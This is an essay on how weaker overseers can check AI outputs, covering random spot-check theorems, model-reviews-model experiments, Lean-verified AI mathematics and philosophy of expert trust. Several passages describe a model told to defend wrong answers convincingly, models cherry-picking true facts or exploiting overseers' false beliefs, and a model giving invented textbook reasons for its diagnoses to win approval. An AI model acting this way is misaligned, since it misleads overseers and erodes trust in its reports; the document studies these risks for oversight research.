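The schedule check is weak because a schedule with one conflict satisfies 199 of the 200 requirements, and each check covers only one of them. Freivalds' test mixes all the columns together, so at least half of all possible coin tosses would reveal a single wrong entry. The strength of this kind of checking depends on the share of possible checks that a false claim would fail. If 20 of the 200 requirements failed, the organizer would need only 29 random checks for 95% confidence. In both examples the model has to commit to an answer before the reviewer makes her random choice, so it cannot place the error where she won't look.

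In the early 1990s, computer scientists proved the PCP theorem, which says that any formal proof can be rewritten so that errors are spread throughout it. A verifier who reads only a small, fixed number of randomly chosen symbols will then catch a false claim at least half the time. The theorem applies only to proofs in a formal language, and language models rarely give people justifications in one.

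### Allowing for a reviewer who makes mistakes

The classical theory assumes that the verifier carries out every check perfectly, which people don't. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a version for human reviewers. To apply it, someone has to supply bounds on two kinds of error for the task at hand:

- *q* is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check the reviewer carries out correctly. It is 1/2 for Freivalds' test and 199/200 for the schedule.
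- *c* is the lowest chance that the reviewer carries out a check correctly.

In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that the reviewer gets wrong. Its overall chance of passing a check is then at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

A reviewer who performs Freivalds' test correctly 98% of the time therefore has a q̄ of 1 − 0.98 × 0.5, or 0.51.

The reviewer keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄, and a failed check ends the review with a rejection. Before starting, she chooses δ, the highest risk of accepting a false claim that she will tolerate, and she accepts once the score reaches 1/δ. If δ is 5%, the score has to reach 20. In the Freivalds example, each pass multiplies the score by about 1.96, so it reaches 14.8 after four passes and 29 after five, and she accepts after the fifth. If she runs out of rounds before the score reaches 1/δ, she rejects.

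The paper's first theorem concerns false claims. For any false claim, and any strategy the model uses,

P(accept) ≤ δ.

The proof relies on the fact that the score doesn't rise on average when the claim is false. In that case, each check passes with probability at most q̄. Passing multiplies the score by 1/q̄, and failing reduces it to zero. A score that starts at 1, never becomes negative and doesn't rise on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This bound holds even if the model adapts its answers to everything said so far.

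The second theorem concerns true claims. It needs one more number, *a*, the lowest chance that an honest model gives an adequate answer to a question. If error-free checking reaches the threshold within K rounds, a true claim from an honest model has

P(accept) ≥ a₁c₁ × a₂c₂ × … × a_K c_K.

A true claim can be rejected because an honest model cites the wrong record or a careful reviewer misreads the right one, and each additional check adds another chance of such a mistake. If the model always answers adequately and the reviewer gets each check right 98% of the time, the theorem guarantees that a true claim passes five checks with probability 0.98⁵, or about 90%. To reduce the risk of accepting a false claim to one in a thousand, she would need eleven checks, and the guarantee for true claims would fall to 80%. Beyond some point she needs better checks, because adding more of the same kind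 would make her reject too many true claims.

In the paper's scheduling example, there are 100 requirements, and the reviewer checks correctly 90% of the time. She needs 332 passed checks to keep the chance of accepting a bad schedule to 5%. If she only has time for 20, she will reject every schedule, good or bad. She may want to follow up on suspicious entries instead of checking at random, and the method allows this as long as a fixed share of her checks stays random. But if that share is one in five, she needs 1,663 checks, because the theorem doesn't rely on the checks she chooses herself to find any errors.

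Zhang and colleagues also ask when several small checks are better than one big one. In their example, the reviewer wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and reject at most 10% of true ones. If she multiplies two 20-by-20 matrices in full, she misses the first target, because her mistakes could let through up to 6.2% of false claims. Five rounds of Freivalds' test meet both targets, accepting at most 3.3% of false claims and rejecting at most 9% of true ones. The comparison depends on an assumed figure for how demanding the full multiplication is. When the researchers halve that figure, the full multiplication also meets both targets.

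The theorems follow from their assumptions, so the dispute is over whether anyone can justify values for *q* and *c*. The structure of the task may be enough to justify a value for *q*, as it is in both examples. A value for *c* is much harder to justify because it has to hold for every possible model, including one that gives accurate answers but presents them in a way that makes the reviewer more likely to misread them. An experiment showing that people check correctly 98% of the time on average wouldn't establish this, because a model could learn to produce the cases in which they make mistakes.

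### Simulations with a model as the reviewer

In the paper's experiments, a strong model answered multiple-choice questions and a weaker model, rather than a person, reviewed the answers. The reviewer could accept an answer, reject it or challenge its weakest part. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder. The table gives the shares of wrong and right first answers that the reviewer accepted unchanged.

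| Questions | Strong model / reviewer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
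| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

Haiku 4.5 separated right from wrong answers well on the science questions but not at all on the harder exam. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood. If so, a dialogue with a more capable model does little to help a reviewer who can't tell a good reply from a bad one.

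In another test, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.6 the correct answers to the science questions and told it to defend wrong ones. Haiku 4.5 accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers. When the researchers also told Sonnet that the reviewer was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These results are little evidence for or against the theorems, which are about checks with a known chance of catching an error. The reviewer models in the simulations questioned another model freely. They followed no prescribed checks, kept no score, and could accept an answer without asking anything. Nobody has yet measured whether people can carry out checks like those in the theorems as reliably as the theory requires.

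### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can avoid human checking errors almost entirely by having a computer check their proofs. They write a claim and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. One project on Reservoir, an index of Lean software, describes formal mathematics as "the one domain where you don't have to trust the worker". The kernel might have a bug, so developers write independent checkers that can recheck the same proof. A public comparison of these checkers went live in 2026, according to Lean's website.

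If the kernel works properly and accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, no matter who wrote the proof or how long it is. A weaker overseer can rely on this without following the proof's steps, and has no stronger guarantee available.

AI companies now publish research mathematics in this form. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026), OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing problems, took responsibility for their correctness and supplied Lean proofs. Lean users can skip part of a proof by typing "sorry" in its place, but Quartz (2026) reported that the ten proofs contained no such gaps.

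OpenAI made a much larger release on October 6. It had given about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, and it published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, which a reader can sometimes confirm with a calculation. Most of the others are general proofs, which a person or a machine has to check step by step.

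Lean has checked fewer than half of them. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure as 300 main results out of 719 manuscripts, or about 42%. OpenAI withdrew the other three manuscripts after one day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the reason was a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting some of the statements they were meant to prove.

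Reports differ on who found the problems. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says that outside experts found the error that led to the withdrawals. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the manuscripts that have no Lean proof.

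Outside mathematicians have so far worked through only a small part of the release. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his area, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean verification. An independent advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

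### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody still has to decide whether that statement expresses the claim people care about. On October 10, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this for the formalized results in the release.

The calendar function that always gives February 28 days can be proved to meet a specification and still be wrong. Suppose a model writes a formal specification requiring only that the function return 28 or 29 for February. The kernel would correctly accept a proof that the faulty function meets this specification. A better specification would require 29 days in leap years and 28 in all others. But if the model has defined a leap year as any year divisible by 4, even this specification is wrong about 2100, and a reviewer will miss the error unless she looks up the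 definition.

In *Updates*, the developer gasstationmanager (2026) warns newcomers to Lean not to trust an AI's proof just because it compiles. He recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate folder and using dedicated tools to confirm that the finished proofs establish exactly those statements. This stops a model from proving something easier than it was asked to, but it can't show that the statements themselves were right.

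Supporters of machine checking can reply that reading a statement is much less work than reading its proof. OpenAI's August document runs to 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), but anyone judging the translation has to read only the formal statements of its ten results and the definitions they use. The reader has to understand the question, but not how to answer it. Most people can do that for a calendar function, but hardly anyone can for a conjecture in operator algebras, so an overseer outside the field would have to ask a specialist whether the formal version is faithful. She is safest when she or someone she trusts writes the statement before the model starts, just as the conference organizer wrote her list of requirements before asking any questions.

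A formal proof can also differ from the written argument that comes with it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. The company said its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it, Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then compared the formal proof, written in Lean, with the paper and found that they don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

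If Hansen is right, the Lean proof still gives good grounds for believing the result, but no grounds for believing the paper's argument, which is the one mathematicians have been trying to follow. A reader who trusted that argument because of the Lean proof could be accepting an unsound justification for a true conclusion.

### Justifications without a formal proof

More than half of the October manuscripts have no Lean proof of their main result, so experts have to check those. OpenAI had faced this difficulty earlier, when it attempted ten research-level problems set by leading mathematicians. It acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of such proofs "is hard to establish without expert review".

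Even experts can be unable to follow a proof because of how it is written. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the manuscript on one of his favorite problems and found it unintelligible. She asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and its answer described at least one of the high-profile results as a serious hallucination. Nobody knows how often that model is wrong about mathematics of this kind, so its answer doesn't settle whether the proof works. In late October, OpenAI said that its model had proved part of another famous problem, on the foundations of Yang–Mills theory in physics. Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do, and that the committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing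 it.

These cases count against the general claim that checking is easier than producing. The average result in the October release took the equivalent of about three hours of computation by ChatGPT Pro, while experts often need months or years to review a major result. Mathematicians would probably still find these proofs easier to check than to discover, so comparing machine hours with human hours is a little unfair. But an overseer has to check in human hours, and if a model can write proofs faster than anyone can read them, she will have to accept some unread or leave them unused.

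Breaking an argument into small steps doesn't always help either. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. A step in ordinary prose may depend on an earlier qualification or use a word in two senses, and a judge who sees only that step can't notice.

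Most of what people ask language models is not mathematical. Zhang and colleagues' guarantees don't cover contested judgments, creative work, or questions whose evidence is inaccessible. They also note that checking a claim against a source doesn't show that the source is correct. If someone formalized the argument for a 20 mph limit on Mill Road, including the sweeping premise that makes it valid, the kernel would accept it, but this wouldn't help the council determine whether that premise is true.

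The overseer can still check parts of such an argument on her own. A councillor can look up whether crashes in the next town fell by a third. If they rose, the argument fails, however well the model defends it. If the figure is right, she has ruled out one possible error, but she can't calculate how much safer it is to accept the recommendation. The conference organizer's random checks had a known chance of finding a conflict because she could list every way her schedule might go wrong, but nobody can write such a list for Mill Road. The councillor also has to rely on her own judgment about whether one street in one year is enough evidence.

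## The view that quality can be judged only from the overseer's own premises

When the councillor decides whether one street in one year is enough evidence, she relies on what she already believes about evidence. Some philosophers think people judge every argument this way. On their view, an overseer compares a justification with her own beliefs and standards of inference, never directly with the truth, so it can persuade her only if it connects with something she already accepts.

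### Concessions, audiences and personal reasons

The English philosopher John Locke described the simplest version of this view in the seventeenth century, in a list of four ways people try to win each other's assent. One was the *argumentum ad hominem*, which for Locke meant "to press a man with consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions". The phrase now usually means an attack on a speaker's character.

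A model can argue from the reviewer's own beliefs that she should reject the faulty calendar function, since she accepts that 2028 is a leap year. If she believes that passing tests prove a program correct, the model can just as easily argue that she should approve it.

Locke recognized this limit when he observed that someone who shows me that I'm wrong has not shown that he is right. He thought people learn only from arguments drawn from "the foundations of knowledge or probability". So Locke supplied the central idea of this view without holding it. Those who do hold it reply that a listener can recognize the foundations of knowledge only by what she already believes about them, so in practice even the kind of argument Locke preferred has to start from her concessions.

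For Govier, only the acceptability of premises depends on the person addressed. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca go further in *The New Rhetoric*, first published in French in 1958. They say argumentation is "in its entirety, relative to the audience to be influenced", because people argue to win an audience's agreement. Their claim covers only arguments less rigorous than formal proofs, so a proof in Lean isn't a counterexample.

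Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca think a good argument must do more than win over a crowd. Besides the people in front of her, a speaker has an ideal audience in mind, such as "all reasonable and competent men", which they call the universal audience. An argument that would persuade only gullible people fails with this audience. But each speaker imagines the audience from her own idea of what is reasonable, so it is never fixed. *Perelman's Universal Audience* (2002) objects that the term shifts between the agreement of everyone, which nobody can obtain, and the agreement that everyone ought to give, which in practice comes from a well-read few. An overseer who asks what reasonable people ought to accept is therefore still using her own standards.

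Hardly anyone disputes that audiences differ in what persuades them. *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* (Wachsmuth, Lapesa et al., 2024) surveys 83 papers and cites two studies in which the audience's personality or ideology often mattered more than the wording of the argument. These findings don't show that an argument's soundness also varies with the audience.

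In *Justificatory Liberalism* (1996), the political philosopher Gerald Gaus applies the idea to a single person's beliefs. He first works out what justifies a belief for one person, and then how people can justify moral and political principles to each other. On his account, whether something is a reason for a person depends on her other beliefs and her norms of inference. The fall in crashes is a strong reason for a councillor who has never thought about unusually bad years, and a weak one for a colleague who has.

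The publisher's description says that Gaus defends a "modest version of cognitive relativism". It is modest partly because he separates closed justification, which depends on a person's current beliefs, from open justification, which depends on what those beliefs would commit her to after she had met new information and criticism. An overseer can therefore be mistaken by her own standards if she rejects an argument that her other beliefs commit her to accepting. Reasonable people often overlook excellent reasons in this way, so Gaus doesn't require all of them to agree before a principle counts as justified.

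Gaus also expects people to reflect only about as much as a normal conscientious person would. This limit matters for an overseer with ten minutes per answer, because her beliefs may commit her to a conclusion she would need a month to reach. Right Reason, a blog critical of Gaus, accuses him of slipping at one point from open justification to demanding actual persuasion. Developers who train a model on an overseer's verdicts face a similar problem, because they can record whether she accepted a justification but not whether she would have accepted it after hearing every objection.

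### The argument in four steps

The case for this view, applied to an overseer and a model, runs as follows.

1. To reach a verdict on a justification, the overseer needs premises, including standards for what follows from what.
2. She can use only the premises she has.
3. If the model supplies a new premise, she has to assess it by others she already holds.
4. Her verdict therefore inherits the errors in her premises.

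A verdict has to rest on something, but not all of it can be stated beliefs. Lewis Carroll pointed out in 1895 that if a reasoner always needs a further premise that her conclusion follows, she will need another premise to connect that one, and so on forever. At some point she has to draw the conclusion without another premise. Similarly, a reviewer who runs the function and sees "28" on the screen doesn't normally infer this from other beliefs. The first step is therefore true only if "premises" includes her habits of inference and perception, which may be reliable even if she can't defend them.

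An overseer can use only the resources she has. Goldman similarly says that a layperson facing two experts can "only appeal to his own justificational resources", though these may include what the experts said in defence of their claims. But an overseer can add to her resources by running a program or opening a reference book, and they don't have to include the premises of the argument she is judging. For example, she can accept a Lean proof without knowing any of its steps.

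Some philosophers would deny that an overseer has to assess a supplied premise against others she already holds. As Goldman reports, Tyler Burge thinks people are entitled to accept what others tell them, without first having evidence about the speaker, provided they understand it and have no stronger reason not to. Goldman replies that evidence about the speaker can remove this entitlement. If you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic, you may reasonably believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. An overseer who knows that training rewarded a model for winning approval has some reason for similar caution. If two models contradict each other, she can't use Burge's principle to decide which one to believe. So in most cases that matter for oversight, she has to assess the premise she is given, although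 she may end up revising an old belief instead of rejecting the new premise.

The conclusion is stronger than the steps support. A false premise affects only the verdicts that rely on it, so a reviewer who is wrong about the year 2100 can still be right about 2028. She may also notice that a false belief conflicts with something else she knows.

Still, careful reasoning alone won't protect her. In *Of the Conduct of the Understanding*, Locke wrote that the "faculty of reasoning seldom or never deceives those who trust to it", and blamed most mistakes on the principles people reason from. He underestimated how often people draw conclusions their evidence doesn't support, but he was right that someone who reasons well from a false principle will reliably reach its false consequences.

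### How one false belief causes two kinds of error

Suppose a reviewer wrongly believes that every year divisible by 4 is a leap year. In the modern calendar, a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 2100 won't be. Several models give her arguments about functions that return the number of days in February, and each argument's conclusion follows from its premises.

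| | Reviewer accepts the premises | Reviewer doesn't accept the premises |
|---|---|---|
| **All premises are true** | "This function gives 28 days for 2028, which is a leap year, so it is faulty." She is right to accept this. | "This function gives 29 days for 2100, which is not a leap year, so it is faulty." She makes a false rejection. |
| **A premise is false** | "This function gives 29 days in exactly the years divisible by 4. Those are the leap years, so it is correct." She makes a false acceptance. | "This function gives 28 days for 2027, which is a leap year, so it is faulty." She is right to reject this. |

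A false rejection means turning down a right answer or a sound justification. In the table, the reviewer makes a false rejection when she doesn't accept true premises, and a false acceptance when she accepts false ones. The same belief about leap years causes both mistakes. She reasons correctly from what she believes, so thinking harder wouldn't help, but looking up whether 2100 is a leap year would.

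An overseer can wrongly accept a justification whose premises are all true if the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The councillor does this if she takes the result from one street in one year as proof that a lower limit will work on Mill Road.

An overseer may also decline to accept a premise because she has no opinion about it. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to an expert field and a layperson can't tell from her own knowledge whether it is true. She may not know the words, or she may understand them but be unable to judge the claim. For example, most people couldn't judge a model's claim that one enzyme breaks down two particular drugs. Goldman presumes that a large share of an expert's premises are esoteric. Suppose an overseer receives 100 otherwise sound arguments that each rest on one esoteric premise, and 80 of those premises are true. She will wrongly reject 80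 arguments if she rejects every premise she can't confirm, or wrongly accept 20 if she lets them all pass. The right policy depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and on the proportion of true premises, which she may not know.

### What the demand for reasons does to experts

The overseer's limits can affect what the people she oversees decide to do, as well as her own verdicts. Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* examines what happens when experts have to justify themselves to the public, and develops a criticism that the philosopher Onora O'Neill made in 2002 lectures.

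Nguyen argues that transparency to the public requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts, but many of the experts' real reasons are not available to non-experts. Experts therefore come under pressure to offer reasons that non-experts can grasp, and this pressure distorts what they say and do.

Most of the dispute is over whether experts' reasons are unavailable to non-experts. Nguyen gives two explanations of why they would be. Some reasoning is fully explicit but takes training to assess, such as a statistician's judgment that researchers have manipulated their analysis to get a striking result. Other reasoning is hard to put into words at all. For example, an experienced pediatrician can tell at a glance, from a combination of skin tone, movement and eye contact, that a baby needs immediate attention. Nguyen's argument requires only that some expertise, not all of it, is like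 this.

Nguyen describes three ways experts respond to the pressure.

- Deception: experts act on their real reasons and invent others for the public. A doctor treats a patient on instinct, then writes down a reason that fits the official criteria.
- Limitation: experts take only those actions for which they can find some genuine public justification. An arts funder considers only plays likely to sell enough tickets, but chooses among them on artistic merit.
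- Guidance: experts use the public reasons to make their decisions. The funder now picks plays for their expected ticket sales.

O'Neill discussed only deception. Nguyen thinks the other two can do more damage because they change what experts do as well as what they say. Stricter checks make deception harder but push experts towards limitation. In the arts case, critics in Congress pointed to the poor box-office returns of plays that the National Endowment for the Arts had funded, and the agency couldn't falsify those figures because they were public. The US Army Corps of Engineers made decisions for over a century without cost-benefit analysis. According to the historian Theodore Porter, whom Nguyen cites, it adopted the method to defend itself after members of Congress accused it of favoritism.

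An overseer could instead judge experts by their results. Nguyen agrees that this is less intrusive than judging their reasoning, but choosing a measure of results can take expertise too. Charity Navigator, a watchdog for donors, for years ranked charities mainly by how little they spent on administration. Nguyen used the ratings and later decided that they had looked good only to someone who knew almost nothing about charities. Past a certain point, spending less on staff makes a charity work worse. US State Department reports on sex trafficking, which count arrests and convictions, have a similar fault. A country that reduces trafficking by reducing poverty will convict fewer traffickers, so it will look worse by this measure.

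These cases all involve people and institutions that feared losing money or reputation. A model has no obvious counterpart to that fear, but training could produce a similar pattern without it. Suppose a model detects a disease from faint patterns across a whole scan, and developers reward it only when a doctor finds its explanation convincing. The model could earn the reward by keeping its diagnosis and giving a textbook reason that played no part in it. It could also earn the reward by diagnosing the disease only when textbook signs are present, but it would then miss faint cases that it used to detect. Claude 3.5 Haiku also gave a conventional explanation instead of the real one when it said it had added numbers by the schoolbook method, though probably not because of any such reward.

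Experts who act out of sight can be corrupt or careless, so Nguyen doesn't argue for less oversight in general, and calls transparency "rough medicine" that is worth taking when the stakes and the risk of corruption are high. Transparency also does less harm when the overseer knows something important that the expert doesn't. For example, a patient knows better than her doctor what she wants from treatment. If a medical model recommends surgery because it gives the longest life expectancy, but she would prefer a shorter life with less pain, she is right to judge the recommendation by her own premises about what matters.

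### Does dependence on premises make correctness relative?

One reply to the four-step argument is that it concerns how an overseer reaches a verdict, which is compatible with there being a fact about whether the verdict is right. Similarly, a table has a definite length even though a person relies on a tape measure to find it. Boghossian (2007) defines epistemic relativism as including the claim that there are no absolute facts about what a given item of information justifies, and the four steps don't establish that claim. They are also hard to reconcile with relativism about truth, since they conclude that the overseer inherits errors. If a premise were true for anyone who accepted it, the reviewer's belief about leap years wouldn't be an error.

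A relativist who gives up the claim about premises can still make it about standards of inference. Any proof that a basic rule of reasoning is correct must rely on some rule, and it is circular if it relies on the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justifying Epistemic Norms* says that checking standards for consistency can't take us very far on its own either, and that consistency may not even be required. For example, a careful author can reasonably believe each statement in her book and also believe that the book contains a mistake, although these beliefs can't all be true.

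Standards also seem to differ between fields. In another essay, Nguyen reports the philosopher Elijah Millgram's view that what counts as a good argument varies so radically that an expert in one field can't tell real experts from fake ones in another. This is a serious practical problem for anyone overseeing a model that answers questions in every field. But some standards could still be better than others. Mathematicians want proofs and historians compare documents largely because they study different things. A circular defence of a rule won't convince someone who doubts the rule, but the rule may still be reliable.

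Gaus doesn't draw the strong relativist conclusion either. The chapter "Taming Relativism" in *Justificatory Liberalism* has sections on why his view doesn't commit him to a plurality of correct norms and on a natural logic of the mind. In *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political*, he accepts that the "free use of human reason leads us to sharply disagree" about politics, but still requires public reasons to justify state coercion. That requirement would make little sense if people shared no standards. Some debate theorists make a human's judgment the standard of correctness, but they choose to do so, and the four steps don't require it.

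The reply is sound, but it gives the overseer no practical help, because she learns only that her verdict can be right or wrong and still has to find out which it is.

### Shared premises and ways of correcting them

An overseer can get more help from premises that nearly everyone holds and that are nearly always reliable. A verdict based on such premises is relative only in the sense that a person had to reach it. For example, a reviewer who multiplies 83 by 97 relies on her own premises about arithmetic, but her colleagues, the model and her calculator use the same arithmetic, so she can check her answer against any of theirs.

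A sceptic may ask what justifies the reviewer in trusting arithmetic or her eyes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* describes one answer, from the philosopher David Armstrong, that some beliefs can be knowledge without a supporting argument if the right natural relations connect them to the situations that make them true. On this view, the reviewer can know that the screen shows 28 because her eyes work and the light is good, even if she has never heard of scepticism. *Convergence without the Internalist Public Justification Principle* likewise rejects the assumption, which it says underlies public reason liberalism, that whatever justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer. It argues for a theory on which justification depends on a person's faculties functioning properly.

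If a theory like this is right, an overseer can have better grounds than she can show. But this covers only part of most justifications. The councillor can't use arithmetic, for example, to work out whether the lower limit caused the fall in crashes.

The reviewer can also correct her premises. Her belief about leap years implies that there was a February 29 in 1900, but she can see in an archive of a British daily newspaper that the issue for Wednesday, February 28 was followed by the one for Thursday, March 1. She can discover her mistake this way without first being taught the rule about centuries. She needs only two premises, that newspapers print the right date and that this one came out every weekday, and she has no reason to doubt either. She will then judge the function for 2100 correctly.

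Teaching is more general than prediction because it can give the councillor standards as well as facts. A colleague can explain to her why a normal year tends to follow an unusually bad one, and she can test the idea on other streets. Locke thought that even the ablest people should consult others, including those less able than themselves, since no one sees everything. But an overseer who had learned enough to judge all of a model's output would no longer be the less competent party, and teaching takes time. Nguyen argues that no realistic public discussion of climate change could last long enough for scientists to teach people the statistics, climatology and computer modeling they would need to appreciate the evidence themselves.

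### When the model chooses what the overseer learns

All these remedies work better if the overseer decides what to look at, but often she can't. Instead, she reads the model's summary, follows its references and asks about what the summary covers.

Correctness still doesn't depend on the councillor's premises, whatever the model shows her. Arithmetic and observation also remain reliable, but a model can mislead her with true facts. Suppose 12 similar towns have introduced a 20 mph limit, and crashes fell in three of them but not in the other nine. A model arguing for approval of the limit tells her only about the three. She checks the figures and finds them correct. If she had picked three of the 12 towns at random herself, the chance of getting exactly those three would have been 1 in 220. Her observations are accurate either way, but they are good evidence about what usually happens only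 if she picks the towns at random.

A model can also choose which of the overseer's beliefs to build on. Suppose she has 1,000 beliefs relevant to her work, and 50 of them are false. If a model built each argument on three of these beliefs chosen at random, about 14% of its arguments would include a false one. A model that had learned which false beliefs win approval could use one in every argument. A person whose beliefs are 95% accurate may therefore do well in ordinary life but badly against a source that has adapted to the other 5%. This is the best reason to take the four-step argument seriously.

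The model's control is most harmful in teaching, because a lesson is a set of premises supplied by the model. A model could get the councillor to accept weak evidence by teaching her that a single well-documented case is enough. She would then apply this standard to later answers, including those from other models, and might feel more competent. The danger is smaller if she can test the lesson on cases she already understands, or if the teacher has no stake in her verdict.

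Testing predictions is more reliable, provided that the reviewer picks the prediction and observes the result herself. If the model picks, it can choose predictions that would come true whether or not the disputed premise is true. The reviewer's simple rule about leap years agrees with the real calendar in every year from 1901 to 2099. A model could have her test the rule on all 199 years, which would make her more confident in a false belief.

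Even choosing years at random would help her only slightly. Under the modern calendar, three of the 400 years from 1600 to 1999 break her rule, so she would need about 400 random draws for a 95% chance of hitting one. Someone who suspected century years were special would need only one check, but the reviewer has no reason to suspect this. She could avoid the search by opening an almanac, if she had some reason to trust the almanac more than the model.

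## The view that the overseer should judge the source instead of the argument

A reviewer who looks up the year 2100 in an almanac only has to decide whether the almanac or the model is more reliable, and no longer has to judge the model's argument about leap years. Some philosophers think people should generally judge the source this way when they can't evaluate an argument themselves. An overseer who can't tell whether an AI's reasons are good can still estimate how likely the AI is to be right.

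The philosopher John Hardwig doubted that a layperson could have good grounds for trusting one source over another. As Goldman reports, Hardwig argued in 1985 and 1991 that laypeople rely on experts blindly. He thought a patient could still gain knowledge from her doctor, even though she lacks many of his premises, can't tell how strongly they support his conclusion, and has never heard most of the objections to it. Goldman replies that she may have her own reasons to believe that the doctor's reasons are good. For example, she might know that his earlier patients recovered.

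### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman concentrates on a harder case, the novice/two-expert problem, in which a novice has to choose between two apparent experts who contradict each other, without becoming an expert herself. She has no opinions on the subject, or none that she trusts, so she can't judge the experts by how often they agree with her. Goldman compares her to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree about a crime. The juror didn't see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is.

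An expert's argument can help a novice in two ways. In what Goldman calls direct argumentative justification, she gains good grounds for believing the premises and for thinking they support the conclusion. A weaker overseer often can't do this. In indirect argumentative justification, she uses how well the expert argues as evidence of expertise. Suppose two models disagree about whether a bridge needs repairs. The first rebuts every point the second makes, and the second never offers a rebuttal. A councillor who can't assess any of the rebuttals might still infer that the first model knows more about bridges, and that its conclusion is therefore more likely to be right.

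Performance in argument is one of five sources of evidence on Goldman's list. All of them have counterparts for AI models.

| Source of evidence | Human expert | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Performance in argument | Answers a rival's objections | Answers another model's objections |
| Agreement of others | Other doctors recommend the same drug | Separately built models give the same answer |
| Appraisal by meta-experts | Degrees, awards and ratings | Results from independent evaluators |
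| Interests and biases | Who pays the expert | What training rewarded, and who built the model |
| Track record | Predictions that came true | Accuracy and calibration on questions whose answers later became known |

Goldman gives little weight to speed and polish in argument, because a well-coached witness can seem better informed than he is. Thomas Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, doubts that performance in argument has substantial weight. A quack can raise objections as quickly as a real expert, and a novice can count the objections but can't tell which are good.

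### Records, rewards and evaluators

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. A novice who can't judge an expert's answer now may be able to check it later. In his example, hardly anyone today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a driver who doesn't know what is wrong with his car can tell whether it runs after the repair. Repeated success of this kind is unlikely to be luck, because such questions usually have many possible wrong answers.

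An overseer can build a record for a model much faster than for a person, by giving it thousands of questions about next month's prices or weather and waiting for the results. She should look at calibration as well as accuracy. A model is well calibrated if the events it calls 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. Calibration alone isn't enough. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a model that forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) says that language models tend to be overconfident, though the studies it cites for this date from 2020 to 2023.

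A model with a perfect record may still make rare errors. One that gets one question in 100 wrong has about a 5% chance of answering 300 in a row correctly. To show with the same confidence that a model errs less than once in 10,000 questions, the overseer would need about 30,000 correct answers in a row. In some fields, the overseer also has few predictions to check. Grundmann gives history and philosophy as examples, and adds that scientists test many of their predictions in laboratories, with results that laypeople often can't understand.

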